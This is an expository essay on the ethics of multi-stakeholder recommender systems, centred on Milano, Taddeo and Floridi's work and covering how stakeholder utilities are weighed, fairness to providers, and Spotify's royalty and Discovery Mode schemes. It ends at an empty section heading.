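# Milano, Taddeo and Floridi on the ethics of multi-stakeholder recommendation systems

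## Recommender systems and the case for judging them by their users

A recommender system is an algorithm that selects or ranks items, such as films, songs, goods, posts or people, for a user. Researchers have mostly judged these systems by how well they serve that user. Silvia Milano, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi argue in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems* (2021) that this standard is too narrow. A recommendation also affects the people who supply the items, the platform that runs the algorithm and society at large, and they think an ethical assessment has to count all of these effects. The article is a conceptual analysis and reports no experiment.

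Milano, Taddeo and Floridi criticise the user-centred approach of designing and judging a recommender only by how well it serves the person who receives the recommendation. They defend the multi-stakeholder approach of considering every party with an interest in the outcome.

### How a recommender works

In *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020) describe recommenders as functions. The input is information about a user's preferences, such as her ratings of films. The output is a prediction of how she would rate or rank films that are new to her. A streaming service can then show her the films with the highest predicted ratings.

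Collaborative filtering, the most common technique, makes the prediction from the behaviour of other users. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994) built an early version, *GroupLens*, to help readers of internet newsgroups find articles they would like in a huge stream. *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering*, an early comparison of such methods, says they assume that one finds interesting things by looking at what people with similar interests like.

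*Predictive accuracy of recommender algorithms* (2024) gives an example. Alice has marked some films as liked or disliked, but not *Scarface*. The system finds the two users whose marks are most like hers. Both disliked *Scarface*, so it predicts that Alice will too. The system needs no information about the film itself.

Predictions like this are easy to check against users' own ratings. One common measure of accuracy is the average absolute deviation, which is the mean size of the algorithm's errors over many predictions. If the system predicts four stars and the user gives three, the error is one star.

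The user-centred idea also has a formal version. Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Personalization*, write a recommender as a function f(u, i, R), which takes a user u, an item i and the record R of past ratings, clicks and purchases, and returns a score for ranking. Let r(u, i) stand for user u's recorded response to item i. They expect a user-oriented recommender to preserve the order of those responses:

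if r(u, i) ≥ r(u, j), then f(u, i, R) ≥ f(u, j, R)

This condition means that if a user likes one item at least as much as another, it must score at least as high. A shop breaks the condition if it scores a little-known seller's lamp above one the buyer prefers. Its scores are then only a way to sort items, no longer predictions about the buyer, and understanding them requires knowing whose preferences went into them and in what proportion.

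### Platforms with more than one side

Many recommenders also involve sellers because they operate inside what economists call a multisided platform, a business that brings together distinct groups that each gain or lose from the other's presence. Burke and Abdollahpouri (2017), in *Patterns of Multistakeholder Recommendation*, give the example of OpenTable, a website for booking restaurant tables. Diners use it for free to find an available table, while restaurants use it to find diners and pay for each reservation.

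Who pays affects how much business gets done. Abdollahpouri and colleagues point out that if OpenTable charged diners, it would take fewer bookings even if it charged restaurants less. They contrast this with a sales tax, which buyer and seller can split in any way without changing the volume of trade. The economists Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole built their theory of two-sided markets on this difference. The theory helped explain why some companies, including search engines, gave their product away.

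The groups on a platform also affect each other in ways unrelated to price. In their 2021 article, Milano and colleagues use Spotify as an example. A large audience attracts artists to the service, but the famous artists there make it harder for a newcomer to find listeners. Since nobody can look through the whole catalogue, the recommender strongly influences which songs reach which listeners. Milano and colleagues treat this power over the market as a reason to ask how the recommender affects everyone in it.

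### The user-centred view at its strongest

That power does not by itself refute the user-centred view. Abdollahpouri and colleagues want research to move beyond this view, but they still call the focus on the user "entirely appropriate", because people would not use a recommender that they believed ignored their interests. Providers and platforms depend on those people using it.

The view is also much easier to apply. A designer who serves only the user has a measurable target. She can tell which of two versions of an algorithm did better by comparing their prediction error or their precision (the share of recommended items that turn out to be relevant). She never has to weigh a listener's enjoyment against a musician's royalties. Milano and colleagues concede that a user-centred system deals with one category of stakeholder and measures utility (how well an outcome serves a party's interests)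 on a single scale, whereas a multi-stakeholder system has to compare utilities measured in different ways.

A defender of judging recommender systems by their users could also argue that this standard makes shops easier to hold accountable. If the only permitted reason for ranking an item highly is that the user will like it, a shop that pushes its most profitable goods has plainly broken the rule. Once the shop's own interest also counts as a legitimate consideration, the shop can describe the same ranking as a fair balance.

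The view is dominant partly for historical reasons. As Abdollahpouri and colleagues recount, the first recommenders either handled things without a price, such as newsgroup posts, or suggested music, films and restaurants without taking part in the sale, so there was no seller in the system to consider. Commercial recommenders later took on wider aims, and companies often added separate "business rules" to promote goods that were profitable or on sale, but academic research still focused largely on the user.

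Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues write in *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) that research on recommender systems still evaluates the end user's experience almost exclusively. Broader evaluation is difficult partly because the standard datasets contain little or nothing about anyone else, and because platforms are reluctant to discuss the other interests they serve. They found an exception at the bottom of a Spotify page on recommendations, where the company states that it prioritises listener satisfaction but that the cost of content, or whether Spotify can make money from it, may influence what it recommends. Defenders of the user-centred view can read this as an admission of wrongdoing, while critics see it as evidence that the view never described how these systems work.

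### The 2020 review

Milano, Taddeo and Floridi approached the dispute by reviewing the ethical literature. For their review, published in *AI & Society*, they searched five repositories for works that paired words for morality or ethics with words for recommendation systems or algorithms. They got 533 results, 417 of them from Google Scholar. Removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts left 50. They read these more closely, added works that the 50 cited, and finished with a corpus of 37. They do not report how many works the close reading removed or how many the citations added. The corpus is a small base for general claims, though they call the literature sparse.

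They sorted its worries into six areas:

- inappropriate content, such as recommendations that clash with a user's values or a region's cultural norms
- privacy, including the profiles that a system can build of people who have shared little, by using what others have shared
- autonomy and personal identity, where the concern is both manipulation and classification under labels, such as "bought a novelty sweater", in which people would not recognise themselves
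- opacity, since users rarely learn why they see what they see
- fairness, mostly in the sense of bias against social groups
- social effects, chiefly "filter bubbles" that shut out opposing views, and political propaganda

To say what kind of wrong each of these involves, the authors drew up a table with two distinctions. One separates losses of utility from violations of rights, which constrain how others may act and which one does not necessarily measure in utility. The other separates immediate harm from exposure to the risk of harm. Their examples fill the four cells:

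| | Immediate harm | Exposure to risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Utility** | Inaccurate recommendations | A/B testing, in which a platform tries altered versions of its algorithm on selected users |
| **Rights** | Unfair treatment | Leaks of sensitive information |

The right-hand column, which covers exposure to risk, needs some defence because a risk may come to nothing. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi argue that a doctor who treats a patient negligently wrongs that patient even if the patient recovers. They put most privacy problems in this column, as exposure to violations of rights, but treat unfair recommendations and encroachments on autonomy as immediate violations.

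The review's main finding is that, in most of the works it covered, researchers judged a recommender by its effects on the person receiving the recommendation, whether they were studying accuracy, privacy, opacity or unfairness. Exceptions included research on political polarisation, which at least partly considered effects on society, and the computer scientist Robin Burke's work on fairness to providers as well as users.

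Milano, Taddeo and Floridi also object to several proposals for giving users more control through adjustable filters, data-sharing settings, or a way to opt out of experiments. They argue that such tools shift the burden of protection onto users. People who cannot manage all the settings have only nominal control, and those with less expertise end up with less protection. The settings can even work against the people who choose them, because a request to hide certain content, or an unusually strict privacy setting, itself reveals information.

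This is a good objection to user controls but a weaker one to the user-centred view, because a platform could judge its recommender solely by what it does for users and still protect them by default. The objection concerns who should do the protecting, which is a separate question from whose interests count.

Milano, Taddeo and Floridi give the example of online shops, which often skew their recommendations towards items that few people buy so that less stock goes unsold. For users, this is a bias because it departs from the most accurate list. The authors think that reducing unsold stock may be a legitimate interest, and that calling it a "bias" makes it impossible to ask how much accuracy the shop may fairly give up for it. A strict defender of users would say none, which is a moral position that needs an argument and can't be justified by measuring accuracy.

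### Where the multi-stakeholder idea came from

The alternative predates the work of Milano, Taddeo and Floridi. In *Recommender Systems As Multistakeholder Environments*, Abdollahpouri, Burke and Mobasher (2017) redefined the recommender as an environment in which recommendations serve several parties, and proposed to evaluate it by the utility each party receives. Burke and colleagues (2025) date the term to 2017, but it had already appeared in the title of a 2016 workshop paper that tested the idea.

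In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Utility Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2016), Burke, Abdollahpouri and colleagues simulated a pay-per-view film service. They took about a million ratings that 6,040 people had given to some 3,900 films and divided the ratings into 30-day periods. An ordinary collaborative filter drew up a list of candidate films for each user. A second step cut this list to ten, prioritizing films from studios whose films the service had not yet shown to anyone.

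Users scored a point for every recommended film they had rated above three out of five, and studios scored a point whenever the service recommended one of their films. The platform scored a point for each user and each studio that had scored at least once, on the theory that both might otherwise leave for a competitor. Compared with the ordinary filter, the adjusted lists lowered the users' total from 1,200 to 1,155, a loss of 3.8%. The studios' total rose by 7.8% and the platform's by 5.3%. The number of different studios on the lists rose from 545 to 746.

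The platform gains partly because the scoring rewards it for every extra studio. More important, the authors do not claim that a point for a viewer is worth the same as a point for a studio, and they ask readers to consider each result independently. So the simulation shows how much viewers lose when the system helps the studios, and the loss looks small. The results do not settle whether viewers ought to bear that loss, a question the user-centred designer never has to face.

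### What the 2021 article set out to do

Milano, Taddeo and Floridi took the idea from the computer scientists, credited them with it, and examined its conceptual foundations. They also added society to Burke and Abdollahpouri's three stakeholders (users, providers and platform). They dated their preprint 25 November 2019, before *AI & Society* had accepted the review. *The Information Society* accepted the article, *Ethical aspects of multi-stakeholder recommendation systems*, in September 2020, published it online on 22 October 2020, and included it in the first issue of 2021.

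Milano, Taddeo and Floridi ask who the stakeholders in a recommender are, how the system takes their interests into account when it makes a recommendation, and which scientific paradigm underlies such systems. They identify this paradigm as neoclassical welfare economics, which treats a person's welfare as the satisfaction of her preferences.

Milano and colleagues pursue these questions only along the utility row of their table, so their evaluation is consequentialist, meaning that it judges an action or a system solely by the value of its consequences. They call this choice "merely pragmatic" and say they do not mean to endorse consequentialism. Designers build consequentialist evaluations into artificial systems more often than any other kind, arguably because these are easier to implement.

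Milano, Taddeo and Floridi classify privacy, unfair treatment and encroachments on autonomy as chiefly matters of rights, so this choice means that their article on the "ethical aspects" of recommenders largely sets aside half of the review's six areas. The article also gives up the most direct way to say that a platform may not treat a musician or a seller in a certain way, however much everyone else gains.

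## Four stakeholders and how their interests conflict

Milano and colleagues sort the parties to a recommendation into four categories:

- users, who receive the recommendation, such as a shopper or a family with one streaming account
- providers, who supply the items, such as hotels on a booking site or musicians on a streaming service
- the system, meaning the platform that runs the recommender, which needs at least to stay in business
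- society, which feels the wider effects, as when false claims about vaccines spread on a social network and weaken herd immunity

In the introduction to their preprint they promise five categories, but they list only these four and never name a fifth.

The categories are roles, and one person or company can have more than one. On a dating site the users are also the providers, since the site recommends them to each other. A film service that makes all its own films is both platform and provider. Society usually includes everybody in the other categories.

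### Conflicts of interest

A dating site serves a user best by finding her a partner she will stay with, but it then loses her as a customer. Milano and colleagues point out that such a perfect match may be worth less to the platform. On the user-centred view, the site should simply make the match, but on the multi-stakeholder view, its interest in keeping her must also be weighed. This is awkward because most people would say that an interest in keeping someone single should not count. Milano and colleagues call some of a platform's interests "legitimate" but offer no test for identifying them.

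Milano, Taddeo and Floridi give an online shop's interest in promoting slow-selling stock as an example of a legitimate interest. Sellers of obscure goods gain from this too, and the shop has its own reasons not to overdo it. In their 2025 article, Burke and colleagues describe a simulated recommender that offers each user the most profitable items with predicted ratings above a chosen cut-off. At 4.9, too few items qualify for the shop to favour profitable ones much, while at 3.0 it has plenty to choose from but users turn down some of its suggestions. Profit peaks at 4.5. The shop's self-interest therefore protects users up to a point, though a designer who cared only about relevance would set the cut-off higher.

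Sometimes a purchase suits both the buyer and the shop but harms everyone else. A shopper may want a single-use plastic product, and a recommender that predicts her taste correctly will offer it. Over many orders this produces waste that she may dislike herself. Milano and colleagues describe the shop's choice as one between an accurate recommendation and a "paternalistic" one that serves the collective interest. "Paternalistic" seems the wrong word, because paternalism means overriding someone's choice for her own good, and a shop that plays down plastic is mainly protecting other people. That is easier to defend, although one can still question the shop's authority to do it.

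Users' interests also conflict with each other. A film service can recommend film A, which other viewers rated highly, or film B, which is new to the catalogue. A is the safer choice for the viewer, but recommending B gives the service information it can use to make better suggestions later, many of them to other people. Computer scientists call this the trade-off between exploiting what a system already knows and exploring to learn more.

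*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) gives an example with more at stake. Five users prefer creator P1 and three prefer creator P2. A creator who attracts fewer than four users in a period leaves the platform. If the recommender sends all eight users to their favourite, P2 leaves after one period, and the three who preferred P2 are left with P1. But one of P1's five users likes P2 almost as much. If the recommender sends her to P2, each creator has four users and both stay. She is slightly worse off and P1 has one fewer user, but the other three users keep the creator they prefer.

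Even a designer who cares only about users must make trade-offs between them, such as deciding whether one user may lose a little so that three others gain a lot. The user-centred view avoids these trade-offs only if "the user" means whoever is looking at the screen at that moment.

### Deciding who counts

Milano and colleagues discuss three objections to the multi-stakeholder approach, all of them about identifying the parties.

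Accounts do not always match people. Members of a family may share a Netflix account, or one person may keep two accounts for different purposes. The system then records a "user" whose tastes match no actual person's, and satisfying those tastes may not benefit anyone in particular. Milano and colleagues call this fragmentation.

Another objection concerns what Floridi calls the level of abstraction, the choice of which features of a system to describe and which to leave out. A buyer, an architect and a plumber can describe the same house differently and all be right. Likewise, a film recommender can treat a household as one user or as several. This choice can change the verdict on a system. A shop's recommender may look successful if the model includes only individual shoppers and their taste for cheap goods. If the model also includes what those shoppers want for the environment, the shop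 may turn out to be recommending too much packaging and too many goods from far away.

The remaining objection is that the list of affected parties has no natural end. Recommending a song can make a genre more popular, which changes fashions and eventually the wider culture. Milano and colleagues think this problem probably has no general solution. It has long troubled consequentialists, especially act utilitarians, who judge each act by its consequences and can never foresee them all. Milano and colleagues advise designers to state whom they are counting and how they measure those people's interests, justify the choice, and leave it open to challenge.

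Milano, Taddeo and Floridi's main reply to the objections is that user-centred systems have the same problems. This is true of shared accounts, which spoil the data under either approach. The reply removes a reason to prefer the user-centred approach, but it doesn't help identify who is using an account. They also understate how much harder the multi-stakeholder designer's task is. She has to choose a level of abstraction for users, another for providers (such as the band or the record label) and another for society, and a mistake in any of them can distort the result.

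The reply that both sides have the same problem fails for the boundary problem, and Milano and colleagues partly admit this. They first say that all three problems arise for any recommender, but then call this one "more specific" to multi-stakeholder recommendation. A user-centred designer has a clear boundary because she counts only the person who gets the recommendation. The obvious answer is that her boundary excludes people whom the system harms, and that including them is worth some vagueness about where the boundary lies. This seems right, but it is a different argument from the original reply.

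### Longer lists

Later authors have tried to make the list more exact. Burke and colleagues keep users, providers and the platform, and add three groups:

- upstream stakeholders, whom the recommender affects through the providers, such as a songwriter who earns royalties when a service plays someone else's recording of her song
- downstream stakeholders, whom the users' choices affect, such as children whose teacher picks books from a list of recommendations
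- third-party stakeholders, who never deal with the system directly but have an interest in it, such as a government agency that enforces the law against discrimination in hiring

The four-category scheme would put many of these people under "society", alongside wildlife reserves and herd immunity. Separate groups make them easier to identify. Burke and colleagues suggest asking providers who is upstream of them and asking users who is downstream of them. The children's books are also a good counterexample to user-centred evaluation, because the teacher is the user, but a list that the teacher loves has still failed if it bores the children.

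Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, also count the subjects of an item as stakeholders, such as a community that a news article describes. They use the word "stakeholder" for consistency with earlier research but warn that it obscures differences in power. A platform and a songwriter are both stakeholders, but only the platform can change the algorithm. They observe that the platform's designers currently decide what is good for everyone else.

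Burke and Sylvester (2024), in *Post-Userist Recommender Systems*, think that even a longer list of stakeholders misses the relations between them, and they want designers to consider these, above all the relations between creators and their audiences. A streaming service could generate songs to suit each listener's taste and save the share of revenue that it now pays to musicians. Anyone who looked only at the relation between listener and system could not tell this apart from recommendation. The four-category approach would cover the musicians' lost income, but it would have more trouble accounting for the lost relationship between musicians and listeners unless one of the parties valued it.

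### Comparing one party's utility with another's

Even when designers agree on whom to count, they have to combine the results. Take an invented example, in which a recommender must choose between two items that have these utilities:

| | User | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| **Item A** | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Item B** | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Suppose the designer gives the user's utility a weight of 0.7 and the platform's a weight of 0.3:

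A: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

B: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57

Item A wins. But the platform's scale was an arbitrary choice. If the designer doubles it, 0.2 and 0.5 become 0.4 and 1.0:

A: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

B: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.72

Now item B wins, although nobody's interests have changed. Doubling the scale has the same effect as changing the ratio of the weights from 7:3 to 7:6. A weight of 0.7 is therefore meaningless until someone specifies how much enjoyment a given amount of profit is worth. Milano and colleagues provide neither weights nor a common scale.

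Milano, Taddeo and Floridi argue that user-centred systems only hide this difficulty, because other parties' interests still enter as unexplained biases. That criticism fits a shop that claims to serve its customers while quietly promoting slow-selling stock, but not a designer who gives the platform no weight. She will choose item A however the platform's utility is measured, so she doesn't need an exchange rate.

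People who belong to two categories further complicate the sum because their losses can be counted twice. In an invented example, ten people live beside a river, one of them buys plastic cutlery, and the litter reduces each person's utility by 0.1. Society's loss is 1.0, but if the buyer's utility as a user also includes her own 0.1 loss, the total comes to 1.1. Milano and colleagues consider putting each person in only one category but find this too restrictive. If the buyer counts only as a user, she is no longer part of the public that has to live with the litter, so the model can't show the conflict between what she buys and what she wants as a resident.

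Boutilier and colleagues want designers to write down their rule for combining utilities, which economists call a social choice function. The rule might add up everyone's utility, or it might maximise the utility of whoever is worst off. With the original figures for items A and B and no weights, B wins under both rules. Its utilities sum to 1.1, against 1.0 for A, and its worst-off party gets 0.5 instead of 0.2. But both rules rely on 0.5 for a platform and 0.5 for a user being comparable amounts. Most auction theory uses money as the common unit, whereas many recommenders cannot charge or pay the parties. Writing the rule down makes the trade-off visible but, as Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge, gives no guidance on which trade-off is right.

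Burke and colleagues describe other methods, such as setting a minimum score for one party. A designer who required a user score of at least 0.7 could recommend only item A. She would not have to compare the two scales, but she would have to justify that threshold.

An auditor can often report a separate score for each party without combining the scores into a total. Burke and colleagues distinguish evaluating a recommender for many parties from optimising it for them, and they sketch a score for musicians. It divides the number of listeners who are not yet fans but who played a recommended song by the artist to the end by the number of existing fans. An artist with 200 fans and 50 such listeners (invented figures) scores 0.25, and a low score suggests that the service is doing little to build her audience. A platform could publish these scores and still rank songs purely by listeners' tastes.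 As a fallback, defenders of the user-centred view can therefore accept that recommenders affect many parties, and even measure the effects, while still designing for users alone.

### Recommenders as social planners

Economists often imagine a social planner, a decision-maker who chooses outcomes for a whole group. Milano and colleagues claim that recommenders function as social planners, because they direct the flow of information between the sides of a platform and so influence what each side gets out of it.

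Comparing a recommender to a social planner plausibly describes its power but is less convincing as an account of its purpose. Economists usually give the planner no interests of her own, whereas the platform is one of the four stakeholders and also sets the weights. Robin Burke was blunter in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (2017), where he wrote that the system owner's utility is ultimately the one to maximise. Other parties' utilities count because the owner's objectives depend on them, so a shop following this principle would look after its sellers as long as losing them would cost it money.

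In *Evaluating recommender systems*, a talk for an online conference at Bundeswehr University Munich in April 2021, Milano argued that a consequentialist evaluation of recommenders faces two problems. The individuation problem is that the real stakeholders may differ from those the system represents, as when several people share an account. The aggregation problem is that the interests of different categories of stakeholder may be hard to compare from a neutral perspective. She concluded that the social planner's perspective is the right one for evaluating recommenders. This is easier to defend than the claim that recommenders are planners, because a selfish platform can fail to meet a standard without disproving it. But adopting the planner's perspective does not determine how much weight each stakeholder's interests should get.

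A planner can still rule out some options before she chooses any weights. In *Persuasion and Welfare*, the economists Doval and Smolin (2021) model an algorithm as a rule that sends signals about people of different types. An observer sees a signal s, forms a belief μ(s) about the person's type by Bayes' rule, and acts on it. Let π(s | θ) be the probability that a person of type θ gets signal s, and let w(μ(s), θ) be that person's welfare when the observer holds that belief. The expected welfare of type θ is then the sum over all signals:

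W(θ) = Σ π(s | θ) × w(μ(s), θ)

A welfare profile lists this number for every type. Doval and Smolin characterise the set of profiles that some algorithm could produce. This set is limited because observers draw sensible conclusions, so a mark of quality is worth little if every seller has one.

Doval and Smolin (2025), in *The welfare impact of recommendation algorithms*, give the example of an online marketplace where half the sellers are good and half are poor. A seller earns 1 if buyers put the chance that she is good at two thirds or more, 0.5 if they put it between one third and two thirds, and nothing if they put it lower. Under these assumptions, four possible policies give the following expected profits:

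| Policy | Poor sellers | Good sellers |
|---|---|---|
| **Full disclosure:** buyers learn every seller's quality | 0 | 1 |
| **No disclosure:** buyers learn nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **One label:** all good sellers and half the poor ones get it | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Two labels:** two thirds of good sellers and one third of poor ones get a strong label, and the rest get a weak one | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The single label works because two in three of the sellers who carry it are good, which is just enough to earn them the full profit. Equal profits are possible only with no disclosure, but the single label gives good sellers more without reducing poor sellers' profits. The planner can reject both full disclosure and no disclosure because neither is Pareto efficient, meaning that someone could gain without anyone else losing. She will prefer one label to two if she gives good sellers more weight, prefer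 two if she gives poor sellers more, and be indifferent if she weights them equally.

Doval and Smolin prove that every efficient profile is the best choice for some set of weights. This result is more helpful in some cases than in others. In their example of a hiring market, where the algorithm can use data on both ability and group, raising one group's average wage lowers the other's by the same amount. Every policy is therefore efficient, and the choice among them depends entirely on the weights.

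The measure of welfare also comes from outside the model. In the marketplace, it counts only the sellers' profits and leaves out the buyers, even though one in three sellers with the single label is a poor one. If the planner also counted the buyers, she could no longer reject full disclosure as inefficient, because that is the policy that gives them the information they want.

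## What is fair between users, providers and platforms

A musician who earns almost nothing from a streaming service may complain that it treats her unfairly, which is different from complaining that it fails to maximise total utility. Milano and colleagues recognise this difference in their 2020 review, where they treat unfairness as a violation of rights, independent of utility. Their 2021 article leaves rights out, so it offers no theory of fairness between stakeholders. When they call something unfair, in a passage on Spotify, they repeat a charge made by the company's critics and give no principle to support it.

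Milano later took up the question in a keynote in Bonn in December 2021, called "Fair for whom? Towards an overarching account of fairness in recommendation", according to her page at the Technical University of Munich.

### Fairness on each side of the market

The review's main distinction, which comes from Robin Burke's *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, is between fair treatment of the people who receive recommendations (consumer fairness) and fair treatment of those whose items the system recommends (provider fairness).

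A bank that recommends its own credit cards needs to be fair only to consumers, since it supplies every card itself. Kiva, a website whose members fund interest-free loans to small entrepreneurs, needs to be fair only to providers, the local organisations that make the loans. Its members are in effect donors, so what matters is how evenly their money reaches those organisations. A home rental site may need to be fair to both consumers and providers. It should show minority tenants homes like those it shows white tenants, and refer good tenants to minority landlords as often as to white ones.

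Consumer fairness can conflict with accuracy. Burke imagines a job site where men click more optimistically than women on highly paid posts. A recommender that learns from clicks will then show men better-paid jobs than it shows equally qualified women. To prevent this, the site has to consider the salaries of the jobs it recommends to each group as well as each person's clicks.

Burke suggests giving providers a budget of artificial currency to bid for places in recommendation lists. Half goes to the protected group and half to everyone else. In an invented example with 1,800 units, 10 minority-owned shops and 90 others, each minority-owned shop gets 90 units and each of the others gets 10. The two groups have equal purchasing power, but an owner among the 90 could object that she has a ninth of what some of her competitors have.

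Both kinds of fairness compare people on the same side of the market, tenants with tenants or shops with shops. Neither determines how much worse a shopper's recommendations may get to give new shops a fair chance. Burke says only that designers will want to limit that loss. Neither concept covers the platform's own share.

Milano and colleagues doubt that one measure of fairness could suit every application, because fairness depends heavily on the social setting. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the United States, where the law forbids racial discrimination in a system that recommends jobs but not in one that recommends romantic partners.

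### How Spotify divides the money

The 2021 article's most detailed example is Spotify. As Milano and colleagues describe it, the company pools subscription fees and divides them among artists in proportion to plays of at least 30 seconds. Critics say this leaves niche musicians with too little, and many prefer a rule under which each subscriber's fee goes only to the artists she plays. The music industry calls this "user-centric" payment, but it is unrelated to the user-centred approach to recommendation, so "per-subscriber payment" is a clearer name.

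Let F be the total of all fees, n(a) the number of plays of artist a, and N the number of all plays. Let f(u) be subscriber u's fee, n(u, a) her plays of artist a, and n(u) all her plays. Leaving out the platform's share, artist a receives:

Pooled: F × n(a) / N

Per-subscriber: the sum, over all subscribers u, of f(u) × n(u, a) / n(u)

In an invented example, two subscribers pay 10 each. One plays a star 90 times, and the other plays a niche act 10 times.

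| | Star | Niche act |
|---|---|---|
| **Pooled payment** | 18 | 2 |
| **Per-subscriber payment** | 10 | 10 |
| **Earnings per play, pooled** | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Earnings per play, per-subscriber** | 0.11 | 1.00 |

Under pooling, 8 of the niche fan's 10 goes to a star he never plays. The critics call this unfair because people who listen more have more say over where the money goes, even though everyone pays the same fee. But pooling pays the same amount for every play, whereas under per-subscriber payment a play of the niche act earns nine times as much as a play of the star.

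Which kind of equality matters depends on what the fee buys. If a subscription is like a series of record purchases, the money should go to the artists the subscriber listens to. If it is more like a gym membership, which buys access to everything, a fan of niche music has no special claim to decide where his fee goes.

Pooling favours artists whose fans listen a lot, however few those fans are, so it doesn't always hurt niche acts as it does in the example. If the niche fan played his favourite 90 times and the star's fan played hers 10 times, the niche act would get the 18.

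### What a change of rule would do

For *Music streaming* (2021), the Centre national de la musique, a French public body, had the streaming service Deezer recalculate its 2019 royalties under both pooling and per-subscriber payment. Heavy listeners, who made up 31% of users, directed 69% of royalties under pooling and would direct 31% under per-subscriber payment. With the switch to per-subscriber payment, the ten most popular artists would lose 17.2% of their royalties, on average several hundred thousand euros a year. Artists outside the top 10,000 would gain 5.2%, but less than €10 each.

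Royalties by genre would change more. Classical music would gain 24%, hard rock 22% and blues 18%, while rap would lose 21% and hip-hop 19%. The critics whom Milano and colleagues cite are therefore right that pooling costs some niche genres money, but the typical obscure musician's income would hardly change. The five largest distributors' share of royalties would rise slightly, from 87.8% to 88.5%, because they hold much of the older music that would benefit.

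CNM's calculation assumes that listening habits and contracts would stay the same, and it puts everyone outside the top 10,000 into one group. Moreau, Wikström and colleagues (2024), in *Alternative payment models in the music streaming market*, used 890 million streams from a leading French service and found that per-subscriber payment would hurt both superstars and the least popular artists. The two results may be compatible, since the average for CNM's large bottom group could hide losses among its least-played artists.

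Some of the unfairness might come from how services count plays. Researchers at Universität Hamburg (2022) found that genres with short songs profit most from pooling. An hour of two-minute songs produces 30 plays, compared with 10 for six-minute songs, and a play earns nothing extra after the first 30 seconds. CNM also planned to test payment by listening time but did not get the data before its deadline.

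*User Centric Revisited*, a 2019 paper on the two rules, finds that per-subscriber payment leads artists to prefer platforms whose listeners have less diverse habits. If the niche fan spread his ten plays over ten acts, his favourite act would get 1 instead of 10. Anyone who worries, as Milano and colleagues do, that streaming narrows people's tastes has reason to hesitate before paying musicians more for fans who listen to little else.

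In its summary of the findings, *Impact of online music streaming services adopting the UCPS*, CNM concludes that one cannot tell from the figures which rule is fairer, because this is a matter of principle or commercial strategy. There are also more than two possible rules. Jensen (2024), in *Rethinking Music Streaming Royalties*, proposes to evaluate six alternatives to pooling.

In late 2023, Spotify planned to stop paying for tracks with very few plays and share that money among the other tracks. In *Spotify New Streaming Threshold* (2023), a set of comments from CREATe, a British copyright research centre, Kenny Barr noted that superstars and major rights holders stood to gain most because the money would be divided according to plays.

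These rules only divide the pot, and its size is a separate dispute. ArtistDirect's *Spotify Celebrates 18 Years in the UK, Payouts Reach Record Levels* (2026) reports that Spotify pays about 70% of its revenue to rights holders, who then pay artists under their contracts. Spotify paid out a record $11 billion in 2025, according to Digimuziek's *20 jaar Spotify* (2026).

In the United States, streaming services may pay songwriters and publishers a lower rate when they sell music in a bundle with other products. Spotify reclassified its American Premium subscription in March 2024 to use this rule, citing the audiobooks it includes. Boles (2026), in *Spotify kept $592m via audiobook bundling, column says*, reports a columnist's estimate that the change saved the company about $592 million in roughly two and a half years. A court case due to start in February 2027 could decide whether Spotify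 can keep paying the lower rate. The two songwriters in the invented example would both lose from such a change, however Spotify divided what was left.

### How Spotify divides listeners' attention

A service can change how it pays royalties without changing its recommender, and vice versa, though Milano and colleagues discuss royalties as though they were part of Spotify's recommender. If Spotify adopted per-subscriber payment but never recommended the niche act, the act would get 10 from its one fan and gain no others. If Spotify recommended the act widely but kept pooled payment, the act would find new listeners but still earn little from those who played it only occasionally.

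The two affect each other. In the invented example, a single play by the light listener directs 1.00 under per-subscriber payment and one by the heavy listener directs 0.11, so labels would care much more about reaching people who seldom listen. CNM could not measure how recommendations affect royalties, because the industry has no agreed way to separate recommended listening from listening people choose themselves.

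An economic model gives some evidence about the effect of recommendations alone. In the version by Schnidman (2026), a label releases a song if it expects the revenue to exceed the cost, and the revenue depends partly on how likely Spotify is to recommend the song. In an earlier version fitted to Spotify data, Schnidman (2024) estimated that the recommender and listeners favour different features, and that producers aim for a mixture of the two. When recommendations in the model were random, labels released fewer songs. The recommender may therefore influence which music gets made, and a fairer division of royalties would not remove that influence.

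Milano and colleagues also claim that Spotify gains from predictable listeners. Following other writers, they say its business depends less on selling music than on collecting user data for advertisers, who can target people more easily if their tastes stay the same. They give no measurements to support this, and Spotify's recent conduct fits the claim poorly. According to ArtistDirect's *Spotify Surpasses 300 Million Premium Subscribers Amid AI-Driven Expansion* (2026), Spotify had 300 million paying subscribers among 777 million users by mid-2026, and had added advertisements and restrictions to the free service to push more people to pay. Siddiqui (2026), in *Spotify is now gatekeeping new music to Premium subscribers*, describes a test that delays new albums by three days for people who don't pay, a condition that record labels demanded.

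A company that mainly wanted data for advertisers would have less reason to turn free listeners into subscribers. Spotify could still gain from predictable tastes if they made subscribers easier to please and keep, but that is a different argument from the article's.

Spotify's Discovery Mode is a better example of the platform's interests affecting recommendations. Spotify cites the scheme on the page where it acknowledges commercial influences on its recommendations, last updated on 12 March 2026. An artist or label selects a song, and Spotify's system is then more likely to recommend it in personalised listening sessions. In return, Spotify takes a commission on the song's plays wherever the scheme operates, which excludes playlists compiled by its editors.

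If the commission were 30% (an invented figure), a song would need about 43% more plays in those parts of the service to earn what it earned before, since 1 / 0.7 is about 1.43. One musician might well gain from joining. But listeners' time is limited, so if every musician joined, the extra chances would largely cancel out while everyone paid the commission. A musician who stayed out could lose plays to those who joined, so each has a reason to join even if all would be better off without the scheme.

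Spotify says in its defence that it recommends only songs that listeners will very probably enjoy, and that it takes account of songs they ignore. This works like a minimum score for the user and may well protect listeners, but it does not help a musician who cannot afford the commission.

### Ways to settle the trade-offs

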